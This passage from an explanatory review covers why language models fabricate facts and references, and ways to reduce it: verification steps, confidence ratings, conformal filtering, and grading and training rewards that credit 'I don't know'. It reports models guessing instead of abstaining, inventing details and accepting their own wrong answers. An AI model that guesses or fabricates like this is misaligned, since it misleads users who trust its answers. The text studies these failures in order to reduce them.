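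| Result | Web search | DBLP, model writes the reference | DBLP, program copies the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completely correct | 28.2% | 47.1% | 82.7% |
| Wrong paper | 18.6% | 15.1% | 15.7% |
| Not found | 30.1% | 1.3% | 1.6% |
| Details missing | 16.4% | 36.5% | 0% |
| Details wrong | 6.7% | 0% | 0% |

Even with web search, the model invented some details, such as changing an author's first name from Ma'mon to Manal and making up page numbers. Using DBLP eliminated these errors, and copying the record also prevented missing details.

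The comparison favours DBLP somewhat, because Szeider built the tool and took the correct references from the same database. Every paper in the experiment existed, so the results don't show whether a model that can search will report that there is nothing to find.

With all three methods, at least 15% of the references were to the wrong paper. A search tool can therefore replace an invented reference with a real but irrelevant one, which is harder to notice because the link works. Requiring a supporting quotation after each sentence makes this easier to catch, because a quotation that isn't in the document, or that doesn't support the sentence before it, is a clear sign of failure. However, the quotations make the answer longer, and somebody still has to compare them with the source.

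### Marking doubtful claims

If there are no documents to quote, the user can ask the model how sure it is of each claim. In *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026), Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv tried several ways of doing this with long answers. The simplest was to tell the model to answer "at a level of granularity that fits your uncertainty", that is, with less detail where it was less sure. They also tried adding an instruction to include only information the model was at least 10%, 50% or 90% confident in. In a test with two open models and 36 biographies, changing the percentage had no consistent effect on errors or detail.

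Asking for ratings after the answer was finished worked better. In a new session, the model received its answer as a list of claims and gave each one a short reason and a confidence score from 0 to 100. gpt-oss-120b scored the correct claim higher in 74% of random pairs of one correct and one wrong claim. The best score based on word probabilities reached 69%.

These scores help rank claims but aren't reliable as probabilities. In Qwen3 4B's biography of the American football player Darrius Heyward-Bey, the researchers removed or blurred every claim the model had rated at 95 or below. Even then, 46% of the remaining claims lacked support. It therefore makes sense to check the lowest-rated claims first, without assuming that the others are true.

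The list is also long, since the biographies in the study averaged 50 claims. If almost every claim scores above 95, the ratings don't show where to start.

### Checking the draft with separate questions

A model can also look for errors in its own draft. *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) describes a procedure in which the model writes a draft, writes questions that would test its facts, answers them, and revises the draft. In one example, ChatGPT listed Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York. The model then answered "Chicago" to a check question about her birthplace and left her out of the revised list.

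The model tends to repeat its mistakes if the draft is still in the prompt when it answers the check questions, so the researchers had it answer each question in a separate session, without the draft. The fullest version added a step that compared each answer with the draft and pointed out contradictions before the revision. These are the results for biographies by Llama 65B, a 2023 base model. The last two columns are calculated from the paper's averages.

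| Method | Factual precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 55.9% | 9.3 | 7.3 |
| Questions and answers in one prompt | 60.8% | 7.8 | 5.0 |
| Separate answers | 63.7% | 7.5 | 4.2 |
| Separate answers, then comparison | 71.4% | 8.8 | 3.5 |

The fullest version removed about half of the unsupported claims but only about one in twenty of the supported ones. Lists of people with a given profession and birthplace lost a larger share of their correct entries. The most precise version reduced the number of wrong names per list from 2.95 to 0.68, but it also reduced the number of right names from 0.59 to 0.38.

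The procedure relies on the model sometimes knowing a fact that it gets wrong in a longer answer. Only about 17% of the names in Llama's original lists were right, but the model answered about 70% of the individual check questions correctly. On a harder set of lists, open questions led to slightly higher precision than yes-or-no questions (22% compared with 19%). In a few examples, ChatGPT tended to agree with whatever a yes-or-no question stated. "When did the keeper take up the post?" is therefore a better check than "Did the keeper take up the post in 1871?"

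Newer results for chain-of-verification are less encouraging. Goren and colleagues tested it on five recent models, including GPT-5.2, against their own method, which makes doubtful claims less specific. When both methods kept the same amount of information, the share of unsupported claims was higher with chain-of-verification, by an average of 16 percentage points on biographies and 21 on general subjects. In *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026), chain-of-verification made almost no difference when models had to give the formation energy of a material, with an error rate of 29.5% compared with 31.3% without it.

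Self-checking did improve results in *Self-Verification is All You Need To Pass The Japanese Bar Examination* (2026), which suggests that many of the original errors came from inconsistency rather than a lack of legal knowledge. The results may differ because a second look can help a model use what it knows but can't supply a value it never learned. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that self-checking without outside data may confirm a wrong answer. A model is unlikely to know much about an obscure lighthouse keeper, so it should answer the check questions from the documents or a search.

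Using a separate session doesn't make the check fully independent either. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images without knowing which model had written them. For every model, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own. A different model is therefore likely to be a better checker.

Adding more questions may not help. *When to Rethink* (2026), which also tested models that interpret images, found that checks became less reliable as the model generated more of its own questions. Each separate question also requires another request. If the answers confirm everything in the draft, the model may just be repeating its errors. Any new claims in the revised version also need checking.

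### Removing or blurring claims until an error rate is met

After all these steps, the user still doesn't know how many errors remain. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, described a way to choose an error rate in advance and remove claims until the answers meet it. The method, called conformal factuality, works as follows:

1. Collect answers to typical requests, split them into atomic claims, and have people mark each claim as true or false.
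2. Score every claim. The researchers got good results by generating five more answers to the same request and counting how many contained the claim.
3. For each answer, find the lowest cut-off at which all the remaining claims are true and stay true at any higher cut-off.
4. Sort these cut-offs from lowest to highest. With n answers and a permitted failure rate α, choose the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
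5. In each new answer, remove every claim that scores below the chosen cut-off and join the rest into a text.

For example, with 50 marked answers and a permitted failure rate of 20%, the formula gives 51 × 0.8 = 40.8, so the user chooses the 41st cut-off. A new answer's cut-off is equally likely to fall in any of 51 positions relative to the other 50, so the chance that the chosen cut-off is high enough is 41/51, or about 80%. Poor scores don't change this chance, but they cause the method to remove more true claims.

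The rate applies to whole answers, so at this setting about 80% of answers should contain no false claims. For GPT-4's biographies, removing about half of the claims raised the share from 25–30% to about 80%. For questions people had typed into Google, removing about a quarter of the claims raised it from 78% to 93%. In a biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy, the method removed a birth date and three nominations for a literary award but kept the main facts of his career.

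The guarantee holds only if the marked answers resemble the new ones. When Chen and colleagues set the cut-off using claims written by GPT-4 and applied it to answers from Qwen3 4B, the share of error-free answers could fall below the guaranteed level, especially in mathematics. Similarly, a cut-off based on biographies of film stars wouldn't guarantee anything about biographies of lighthouse keepers.

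An empty answer also counts as error-free, and strict settings produced many answers that were empty or too vague to be useful. When a source document is available, though, a small model can do the scoring. One that checks whether the document supports a claim did at least as well as large language models, using less than a hundredth of the computing.

Goren and colleagues make doubtful claims less specific instead of deleting them. The model rewrites a date such as "March 3, 1920" as "March 1920", then "1920", then "1920s", and rates its confidence in each version. The method keeps the most detailed version with a confidence rating above a cut-off. This did better than deletion by an average of 21% on biographies and 13% on general subjects, on a summary measure of error across different levels of detail.

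A biography of the film director George Cukor by gpt-oss-20b shows what a stricter cut-off costs:

| Cut-off | Unsupported claims | Information kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 100% |
| 75 | 38% | 68% |
| 98 | 17% | 18% |

The version with a cut-off of 75 still gave Cukor's year of death as 1993, ten years too late. The version with a cut-off of 98 included the sentence "At the end of his life, Cukor was an older adult."

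Language models judging usefulness chose the blurred answer in 58 of 100 pairs and the original in 21, with 21 ties. But for GPT-5.2, the most accurate of the five models on biographies, they chose the original in 12 of 20 pairs and the blurred answer in 3. Blurring removes detail even from answers with few errors, so it is less worthwhile with a more accurate model. In a small trial, blurring also raised the average time gpt-oss-20b took to produce a biography from 8.5 to 79.8 seconds.

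### The keeper's biography from start to finish

The details below are invented to show what each change might do to the biography.

| Change | What happens to the biography |
|---|---|
| Original request | It has 800 words and ten references, six of them invented |
| Permission to write "not found" | The date of birth disappears, and the model suggests looking in the parish registers |
| "Up to ten" references | The list shrinks to five, one of them invented |
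| 800 words as a maximum | The text shrinks to 350 words and loses a passage on the history of lighthouses |
| Documents and quotations | A story about a shipwreck disappears because no document mentions it, and only the two works that mention the keeper remain as references |
| Confidence ratings | The year of appointment, 1871, has the lowest rating |
| A separate check question | A second model finds 1873 in the documents and the user corrects the year |
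| Blurring | "Trained in Riga", which the documents only hint at, becomes "trained on the mainland" |

The final biography has about 250 words and two references. The requester has lost eight references, but six of them didn't exist and the other two didn't mention the keeper.

The first four changes are worth making for almost any obscure subject. They add only a few sentences to the request, although someone has to find the documents. The last three require extra requests and more reading. They make sense if the biography will be printed, but someone who only wants to know whether the keeper is worth researching can skip them and open the two references.

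## Grading answers: how scores that punish "I don't know" reward guessing

Allowing a model to write "not found" may conflict with habits it acquired while its developers were testing and selecting it. Most tests give no credit for "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that this grading explains why models still fabricate after training that should have stopped it. In April 2026, *Nature* published a revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, which included an experiment on four leading models. Three of the four authors work or have worked at OpenAI.

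### What next-word training produces by itself

Even before anyone grades its answers, a base model can only guess at a person's birthday that wasn't in its training text, because birthdays follow no pattern.

Kalai and colleagues make this precise by linking two tasks, generating valid text and recognising it. Imagine a recognition test in which half the items are valid texts and half are plausible errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every text. If there are E possible errors, we count the model as accepting a text when its probability is above 1/E and rejecting it otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that

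share of errors in generated text ≥ 2 × (share of mistakes on the recognition test) − V/E − δ

Here V is the number of valid texts, so V/E is tiny when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the share of the model's output above the cut-off and the share of the training text above it. Next-word training tends to keep δ small, because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions with a simple rescaling of its probabilities.

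The factor of two arises because each error makes up 1/(2E) of the recognition test, but a model that accepts it must generate it with a probability above 1/E, which is more than twice as much. A model can also wrongly reject valid texts by giving them very little probability. If it is calibrated, the probability that those texts should have had goes to other texts below the cut-off, and nearly all of those are errors.

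For example, a model that doesn't know someone's birthday and spreads its guesses evenly gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the cut-off of 1/364. It therefore rejects every date, including the right one, and gets the valid half of the test wrong. The formula then gives an error rate of at least 2 × 50% − 1/364, or 99.7%, which is also the chance of guessing a birthday wrong.

To estimate how often a model faces such questions, Kalai and colleagues use a method Alan Turing devised. If many things in a sample appear only once, the next thing drawn is likely to be new. Suppose the training text mentions birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of those are the only mention of that person's birthday. About 20% of further mentions would then concern people whose birthdays were not in the training text. A base model should therefore get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, if the questions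 cover the same mix of famous and obscure people as the text.

The exact bound is weaker because it subtracts corrections, the largest of which shrinks as the number of training examples grows. With a share of 20%, it guarantees an error rate of at least about 8% for a million examples and about 19% for a billion. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* also describes a calibrated model whose error rate is barely above the bound, so no proof could raise the bound much.

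Adding "I don't know" to the training text would not remove the problem. A calibrated model would produce the phrase about as often as it appears in the text, but calibration does not require the model to use it only when it lacks the fact. A model that always replied "I don't know" would never fabricate, but it would be useless at predicting text.

The theory describes facts that follow no pattern, and it fits references less well. Authors publicise their work, so most references appear many times in the training text, yet models often invent them. Kalai and colleagues answer that the theory gives only a minimum rate of fabrication, and that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. They also cite experiments by Miao and Kearns (2026) that largely support the link between fabrication and facts that appear only once in the training text.

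Demand adds to this baseline, and Naboulsi's results suggest how the two combine. In two of the three model families, post-training made citations far more frequent but hardly changed how often an answer with citations contained a fake one. In those families, next-word training seems to have determined how reliable the citations were, and post-training seems to have determined how often the model gave them.

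### Why a right-or-wrong test never rewards abstention

On a test that gives one point for a right answer and zero for anything else, abstaining always scores zero. Since at least one possible answer is right, the model must give some answer a chance of being right, however uncertain it is. Guessing that answer has an expected score above zero, so abstaining is never the best choice.

Guessing can add very little to a model's score while producing many false statements. A model that guesses 365 unknown birthdays can expect one correct answer and 364 false statements, and only the correct answer affects its score.

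The proof assumes that every question has a right answer. On an unanswerable question, guessing and abstaining both score zero, so the grading still gives no reason to abstain. A model that can't tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones scores highest by answering them all.

To illustrate the problem, Kalai and colleagues tested two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, such as which years a Mexican politician was vice president. The models answered the questions first as written, and then with a note that only fully correct answers would earn credit, "so make your best guess if unsure".

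| Model and request | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, plain question | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5 mini, plain question | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5 mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

On the plain questions, o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5 mini but gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. A penalty of more than about a twelfth of a point per wrong answer would put GPT-5 mini ahead.

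The two GPT-5 mini rows also test demand directly, because the model and the questions stayed the same. The instruction to guess raised the model's share of right answers by 5.8 percentage points and its share of wrong answers by 55.9. If the answers it had already given did not change, only about one in eleven of the new ones was right. Among the questions it answered, the error rate rose from 57% to 78%.

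Users who ask for guesses know to distrust them, but right-or-wrong grading may teach models to guess when users haven't asked them to.

### The correctness threshold

The obvious remedy is to penalise wrong answers. Suppose a right answer scores 1, an abstention scores 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. If a model's answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p)L

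Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero, which means that p(1 + L) must be greater than L. The correctness threshold is therefore

t = L/(1 + L)

A model should answer when its probability of being right is above t and abstain when it is below. The table applies this rule to a model that is 60% likely to be right.

| Penalty L | Threshold t | Expected score of an answer | Better choice |
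|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 | Answer |
| 1 | 50% | 0.6 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.2 | Answer |
| 3 | 75% | 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 | Abstain |
| 9 | 90% | 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3.0 | Abstain |

A grader can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving t points for an abstention and none for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 75%, a model with a 60% chance of being right gets 0.75 points for abstaining, compared with an average of 0.6 for answering. Kalai and colleagues mostly used this version because it is easier to explain.

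The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on how much harm it could do. In November 2025, the researchers asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek what "PGGB" stands for, and each invented a different phrase (DeepSeek's was "Perfect Guard Group Buy"). Mistakes like these usually do little damage, but an invented weight limit for a lift could kill someone.

Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea, and many human exams do it. Students know how an exam treats wrong answers and adjust how much they guess. A model can't adjust to a penalty it hasn't been told about, so Kalai and colleagues add an "open rubric", which states the scoring rule in the question itself.

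### How popular tests treat "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues examined ten tests that appeared on four well-known leaderboards in mid-2025 to find out how common right-or-wrong grading is. The tests included multiple-choice exams such as MMLU-Pro and GPQA, the expert questions of Humanity's Last Exam, and SWE-bench, in which models repair software. "I don't know" earned essentially no credit on nine of the ten.

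The tenth, WildBench, may still favour fabrication. A language model grades replies to real users' requests from 1 to 10. A reply that does not help in any meaningful way scores 3 or 4, and an honest "I don't know" could fall in that range. A fair reply with some problems, such as hallucinations, scores 5 or 6.

Besides accuracy, Humanity's Last Exam measures how closely models' stated confidence matches their results. However, a model could get a perfect score on this measure by fabricating every answer and reporting 0% confidence each time.

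The survey covers only ten tests, and not all of them bear on fabrication. If a model tries to repair a program and fails, the user may lose only some time. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests language models, says that attempts that may not work are useful in coding, but that a model should never make up facts. Right-or-wrong grading does the most harm on tests of factual recall, which were a minority of the ten.

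### Answering twice and comparing

Kalai and colleagues then tested whether ordinary grading would discourage a developer from adopting an effective remedy. They used a consistency check, in which the model answers a question twice, independently, and then judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer. Otherwise, it says "I don't know".

The check relies on invented answers varying between attempts. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

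They ran the check on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions in February 2026, with and without the scoring rule stated in the question. Each cell below gives a model's average score without the check, then with it.

| Model | Accuracy, rule hidden | Accuracy, rule stated | Penalty of 1, rule hidden | Penalty of 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 to 0.61 | 0.71 to 0.73 | 0.43 to 0.52 | 0.46 to 0.55 |
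| GPT-5 | 0.49 to 0.42 | 0.50 to 0.51 | 0.05 to 0.28 | 0.18 to 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 to 0.36 | 0.49 to 0.51 | 0.02 to 0.21 | 0.22 to 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 to 0.34 | 0.46 to 0.47 | 0.07 to 0.14 | 0.14 to 0.17 |

The check cut GPT-5's wrong answers from about 44% of the questions to 14%, but the model's accuracy (first column) fell from 0.49 to 0.42. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check. With a stated penalty of 1, the check raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30.

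The gains in the second column mean less than they seem to. Abstaining is pointless when wrong answers aren't penalized, so the researchers replaced the check with a step in which the model chose the better of its two answers. This slightly improved accuracy, but it doesn't involve abstaining.

The check also raised every score in the third column, where the penalty applied but the models didn't know about it. So the penalty alone makes the check worth adopting. Stating the rule also helps, because it changes how the models answer. Without the check, stating the rule raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. It added only 0.02 to 0.05 when the check was in place.

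Accuracy alone can understate how many questions a cautious model can answer correctly. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, left about a third of the plain questions unanswered and scored 0.37, but it scored 0.46 when told to guess.

Stating a rule did not make the models cautious enough. They nearly always abstained more as the threshold rose. But without the check, all four scored below zero with penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have scored higher by never answering. They were far more confident than their accuracy justified.

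The experiment covers only short questions with a single answer, and the researchers did not tune the models or equalise their costs. The check takes three requests instead of one. It also can't detect an invented answer that the model repeats, which is presumably why GPT-5 still answered 14% of the questions wrongly.

### AA-Omniscience and the newest models

One widely used test already penalises wrong answers. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a set of 6,000 questions on 42 topics, from law and health to software engineering. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version, reports three figures:

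- accuracy, the share of all questions that the model answers correctly
- the net score, which adds a point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer, on a scale from −100 to 100
- the hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right, including those it declined or answered only in part

The net score uses a penalty of 1, so its correctness threshold is 50%. The hallucination rate is not the share of answers that are wrong. On the plain SimpleQA questions, GPT-5 mini would have a hallucination rate of 25%, although 57% of the answers it gave were wrong. The rate for o4-mini would be 97%.

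According to Artificial Analysis, all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones when the test first appeared. The leading models now do much better, but they still differ greatly in how often they guess. Some of the figures below are calculated from the published ones.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 | 11% |
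| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 | 69% |

Fable 5.1's accuracy is about nine points higher than Carbon's, but Carbon's net score is eight points higher because it declines most of the questions it can't answer. Fable is the better choice if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right answer does good, and Carbon is better if it does more harm than that.

In November 2026, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis) reported hallucination rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. When Astra did not answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer about three times in five. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy and Astra the second highest. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate on the earlier v1.1 leaderboard, at 4%.

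OpenAI's models have improved on this measure, but not steadily enough to show a clear trend. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that, on the older set of questions, the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by four points. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate was 59%, but that doesn't necessarily mean the newer model is worse, because it was tested on version 1.1, which dropped questions that had become too easy.

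These results also count towards the company's main ranking of models. In the version that Artificial Analysis (2026) launched in October, accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the total score and non-hallucination 5%. Accuracy has more weight, but the ranking can still discourage guessing. For example, a model might get 60% of the questions right, get 20% wrong and decline the rest. If non-hallucination means 100% minus the hallucination rate, one more guess would raise the model's total only if it were at least 77% likely to be right. The threshold would be lower for a model with less knowledge.

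### Would better grading change how models behave?

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely say how confident a model should be before it answers, and that tests that don't state this either are closer to real use. They still argue for stating it, because that removes any doubt about what the model should do. A model that scores well at every penalty has shown that it can guess when asked to and abstain when mistakes are heavily penalized.

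However, a model could learn to abstain only when a question states a penalty, and to guess the rest of the time. It would get full marks on tests that always stated the penalty, but would still fabricate for ordinary users. A good set of tests would therefore include some questions that don't mention a penalty but still penalise wrong answers. A company building a product on a model could also state a threshold in its standing instructions, so that users would not have to.

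Models may not follow a stated confidence threshold in longer answers either. In Goren and colleagues' test, changing the threshold made no consistent difference to the biographies. A biography contains dozens of claims, and the model has to apply the threshold to each one as it writes.

A more basic doubt is whether test scores drive training at all. Kalai and colleagues say that developers optimise for scores throughout their work, including when choosing data and deciding which version of a model to release. Some evidence supports this, such as Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reported results on several of the tests in the survey. But their paper does not show that any developer rejected a remedy because it lowered a score.

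Some evidence counts against the idea that grading drives guessing. OpenAI released GPT-5 mini although it was less accurate on SimpleQA than o4-mini. In Naboulsi's experiment, most of the rise in fabricated citations came before any training with rewards. The worked examples could have taught the models to answer every question, whatever the tests measured.

Recent progress fits the theory but doesn't prove it. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes part of that model's gain in the company's own ranking to fewer hallucinations, so at least one prominent leaderboard now rewards caution. But Google may have wanted fewer hallucinations because customers complained about them. Experiments that train the same model with different rewards are a better test of cause and effect.

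### What caution costs

The consistency check shows how many right answers a model loses when it abstains more. The figures below are for questions with no stated rule, and the shares of wrong answers are calculated from the scores above.

| Model | Right answers lost | Wrong answers avoided | Penalty above which the check pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10 points | 19 points | 0.53 |
| GPT-5 | 7 points | 30 points | 0.23 |
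| Grok 4 | 13 points | 32 points | 0.41 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 points | 10 points | 0.30 |

For GPT-5, the check is worthwhile if the harm from a wrong answer is more than about a quarter of the benefit from a right one. That is true of most factual questions, unless the user plans to look up the answer anyway. The check helps Gemini 3 Pro less, because the model was right more often without it and loses about one right answer for every two wrong ones it avoids.

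A high threshold makes a model withhold more true answers. At 90%, a model that is 85% sure of each of 100 answers should give none of them, which avoids 15 false statements but withholds 85 true ones. That may be right for drug doses, but it would make a model useless for suggesting books to look up. With a high enough penalty, a model that never answers can rank first. This is a good reason to report accuracy next to any penalised score, as AA-Omniscience does.

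Part of this drawback comes from treating "I don't know" as the only alternative to a confident answer. A model that writes "I would guess 1871, but check the parish registers" gives the user the likely date and a warning. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their three categories of right, wrong and abstain don't cover such an answer, and they would like tests to include it.

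## Training a model: rewards that suppress abstention and rewards that restore it

Kalai and colleagues argue that test scores lead developers to choose models that guess. Training rewards act more directly because they change the model itself. In a common procedure, the model writes several answers to one question and a program scores them. Training then makes each answer more likely if it scored above the group's average and less likely if it scored below.

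Suppose a right answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0. The model writes eight answers to a hard question: one is right, six are wrong and one is "I don't know". The average score is 1/8, so training makes the right answer more likely and the other seven, including "I don't know", less likely. If none of the eight is right, they all score 0 and training changes nothing. Training can therefore make "I don't know" less likely but never more likely, and after thousands of questions the model answers nearly everything.

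### Rewards for correct final answers

Developers often use this kind of reward for mathematics, because a program can check the final answer. Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured its effect on how often a model declines to answer. They needed problems that looked solvable but weren't, so they had OpenAI's o3-mini alter competition problems. It could delete a necessary fact, make one vague, add an impossible condition, ask about something the problem never mentioned, or delete the question.

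In one problem, somebody writes consecutive whole numbers starting with 1 on a blackboard and erases one. The remaining numbers average 35 7/17, so the erased number is 7. Without the words "starting with 1", the answer could also be 37, if the numbers ran from 27 to 44. Given the problem without those words, a model trained in the standard way assumed without basis that there were 18 numbers and answered 37. The researchers checked by hand a sample of the problems o3-mini had altered and found that about 87% were unanswerable.

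They trained four small open models on about 40,000 of the original problems. Each problem came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer, but the training never rewarded that reply. Training reduced refusals of unanswerable questions, by more than 80% in some cases. Qwen2.5 7B Instruct declined 30% of one set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards.

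Song and colleagues then repeated the training with 10% of the problems replaced by unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned the point. In each cell, the first result is from standard training and the second is from training with the 10% mix.

| Model | Declined, unanswerable word problems | Declined, unanswerable factual questions | Right, MATH-500 | Right, AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
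| Qwen2.5 7B | 1% to 81% | 1% to 94% | 70% to 70% | 55% to 47% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 8% to 85% | 9% to 99% | 72% to 72% | 57% to 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% to 79% | 1% to 70% | 43% to 40% | 15% to 12% |
| Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B | 0% to 4% | 16% to 35% | 70% to 70% | 57% to 47% |

Three of the four models recovered far more caution than they had lost. The smallest barely changed on word problems until the share of unanswerable problems in training reached 30%. Larger shares reduced accuracy on solvable problems more. At 50%, Qwen2.5 7B's average accuracy on these problems fell from about 55% to 45%. The AMC column looks worse than the rest, but that test has only 40 problems.

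The 99% in the table is hard to interpret because all the answerable questions in the study were mathematical, so the results don't show whether the model also became too cautious about factual questions it could answer. The model still received no reward for saying "I don't know" to a sound problem it couldn't solve. The added problems teach a model to recognise defective questions, which is useful, but they give it no incentive to say that it can't recall a reference.

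Released models show a similar pattern. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) compared two reasoning models with ordinary models from the same developers on six sets of requests for long factual answers. DeepSeek R1's factual precision was 44.7%, compared with 55.0% for DeepSeek V3, and QwQ 32B's was 38.3%, compared with 51.4% for Qwen 2.5 32B. The researchers suspect that the training rewarded mathematics and programming and neglected facts. The models in each pair may differ in more than their rewards, so this is only an inference. Longer answers can't be the whole explanation, because R1 also made fewer supported claims per answer than V3.

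### Rewards for longer and better-informed answers

Most requests have no single right answer that a program can check, so developers ask people or another model which of two answers is better and train on those preferences. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) found that the standard reward often favours longer, more detailed answers, and that training on it tends to produce more false claims.

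Their pilot experiment suggests that the source of the details matters too. They had Llama 2 7B write biographies both from memory and with retrieved documents. The biographies written with documents were much more accurate. They trained the model to imitate those biographies, and then to prefer them to the ones from memory. For comparison, they trained another version on the biographies from memory, and taught it to prefer the more accurate ones.

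| Training | Factual precision | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.1% | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| Imitate biographies written with documents | 35.7% | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| The same, then prefer them to ones from memory | 23.5% | 12.7 | 34.9 |
| Imitate its own, then prefer the more accurate | 41.6% | 15.4 | 20.7 |

Training on more accurate biographies made the model less accurate. It learned to write as much as an author with documents would, but it had no documents when it was tested. The preference step added 11.2 false claims per biography. At a constant error rate, the extra claims would have added about 6.6, so the other 4.6 came from a higher error rate. The reward favored details that the model didn't have, which is close to requiring a set number of items.

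The same mechanism might explain why most of the rise in fabricated citations in Naboulsi's experiment came from worked examples. Examples full of references a model has never learned would teach it to write references without teaching it which ones exist.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, trained copies of the same model on the same questions, changing only the reward. Each question had a checklist of points that a good answer should cover. When the reward was simply the share of the checklist covered, Qwen3 4B went from 16 to 36 factual claims per answer, and the share of answers with no unsupported claim fell from 21.4% to 9.7%.

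Here the reward increased false statements mainly by increasing the number of statements, so that fall doesn't mean that each claim became less reliable. If claims were independent, the original 21.4% would imply that about 91% of single claims were supported. At that rate, only about 3% of answers with 36 claims would have every claim supported, and the actual figure was three times as high. This calculation is rough, because errors cluster and the figures average four different tests. But Wang and colleagues also report that support for individual claims changed much less than their other measures.

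To fix this, Lin and colleagues treated factual requests separately. For those, they trained Llama 2 70B on answers written from its own knowledge and on preferences for its more accurate answers. Precision on biographies was 5.6 points higher than with standard training. On general requests, a judge preferred the new model's answers to the standard model's 51.2% of the time, so it seemed no less helpful.

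Amatya and colleagues retrained these models with substitutes for the unreleased parts. They confirmed the gain in accuracy, but the judge preferred the new model only 37.7% of the time. Part of that loss may come from the judge, since one that favors long answers would mark down a model for leaving out details it had not learned.

### Giving credit for "I don't know"

A reward with three values can make abstention worthwhile. Suppose a right answer earns 1, an abstention earns a and a wrong answer loses L. Answering then has the higher expected reward when its probability p of being right satisfies

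p > (a + L)/(1 + L)

When a = 0, this is the correctness threshold for graded tests. Training studies usually set L to 1 and vary a, which gives a threshold of (1 + a)/2. Abstaining then has a higher expected reward than answering when the model's confidence is below 25% for a = −0.5, below 50% for a = 0, and below 75% for a = 0.5.

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (January 2026), Jha, Mahajan and colleagues trained two small models with different values of *a*. The questions came from medical entrance exams and had four options plus "I don't know". The threshold column below follows from the formula.

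| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite 3.3 2B: right, wrong, abstained | Qwen3 4B: right, wrong, abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | – | 44.8%, 48.6%, 6.6% | 65.4%, 27.3%, 7.3% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1%, 50.8%, 0% | 60.6%, 39.3%, 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4%, 46.4%, 7.0% | 60.0%, 33.3%, 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0%, 6.0%, 78.0% | 55.7%, 27.0%, 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0%, 0%, 100% | 48.0%, 10.3%, 41.0% |

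The row for −0.5 fits the formula exactly. A blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so abstaining never earns more on average than guessing, and both models stopped abstaining. As in the mathematics experiment, the reward overrode the prompt's instruction, which throughout was to answer only if certain.

The higher reward settings reduced wrong answers, but they also reduced right answers considerably. With a reward of 0.3, Qwen's rates of wrong and right answers were both 17 percentage points lower than the untrained model's. That is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good. A reward of 0 lowered Qwen's rate of right answers by about ten points and barely reduced its rate of wrong ones. The test had only about 100 questions, though, so any of these percentages could be off by as much as ten points.

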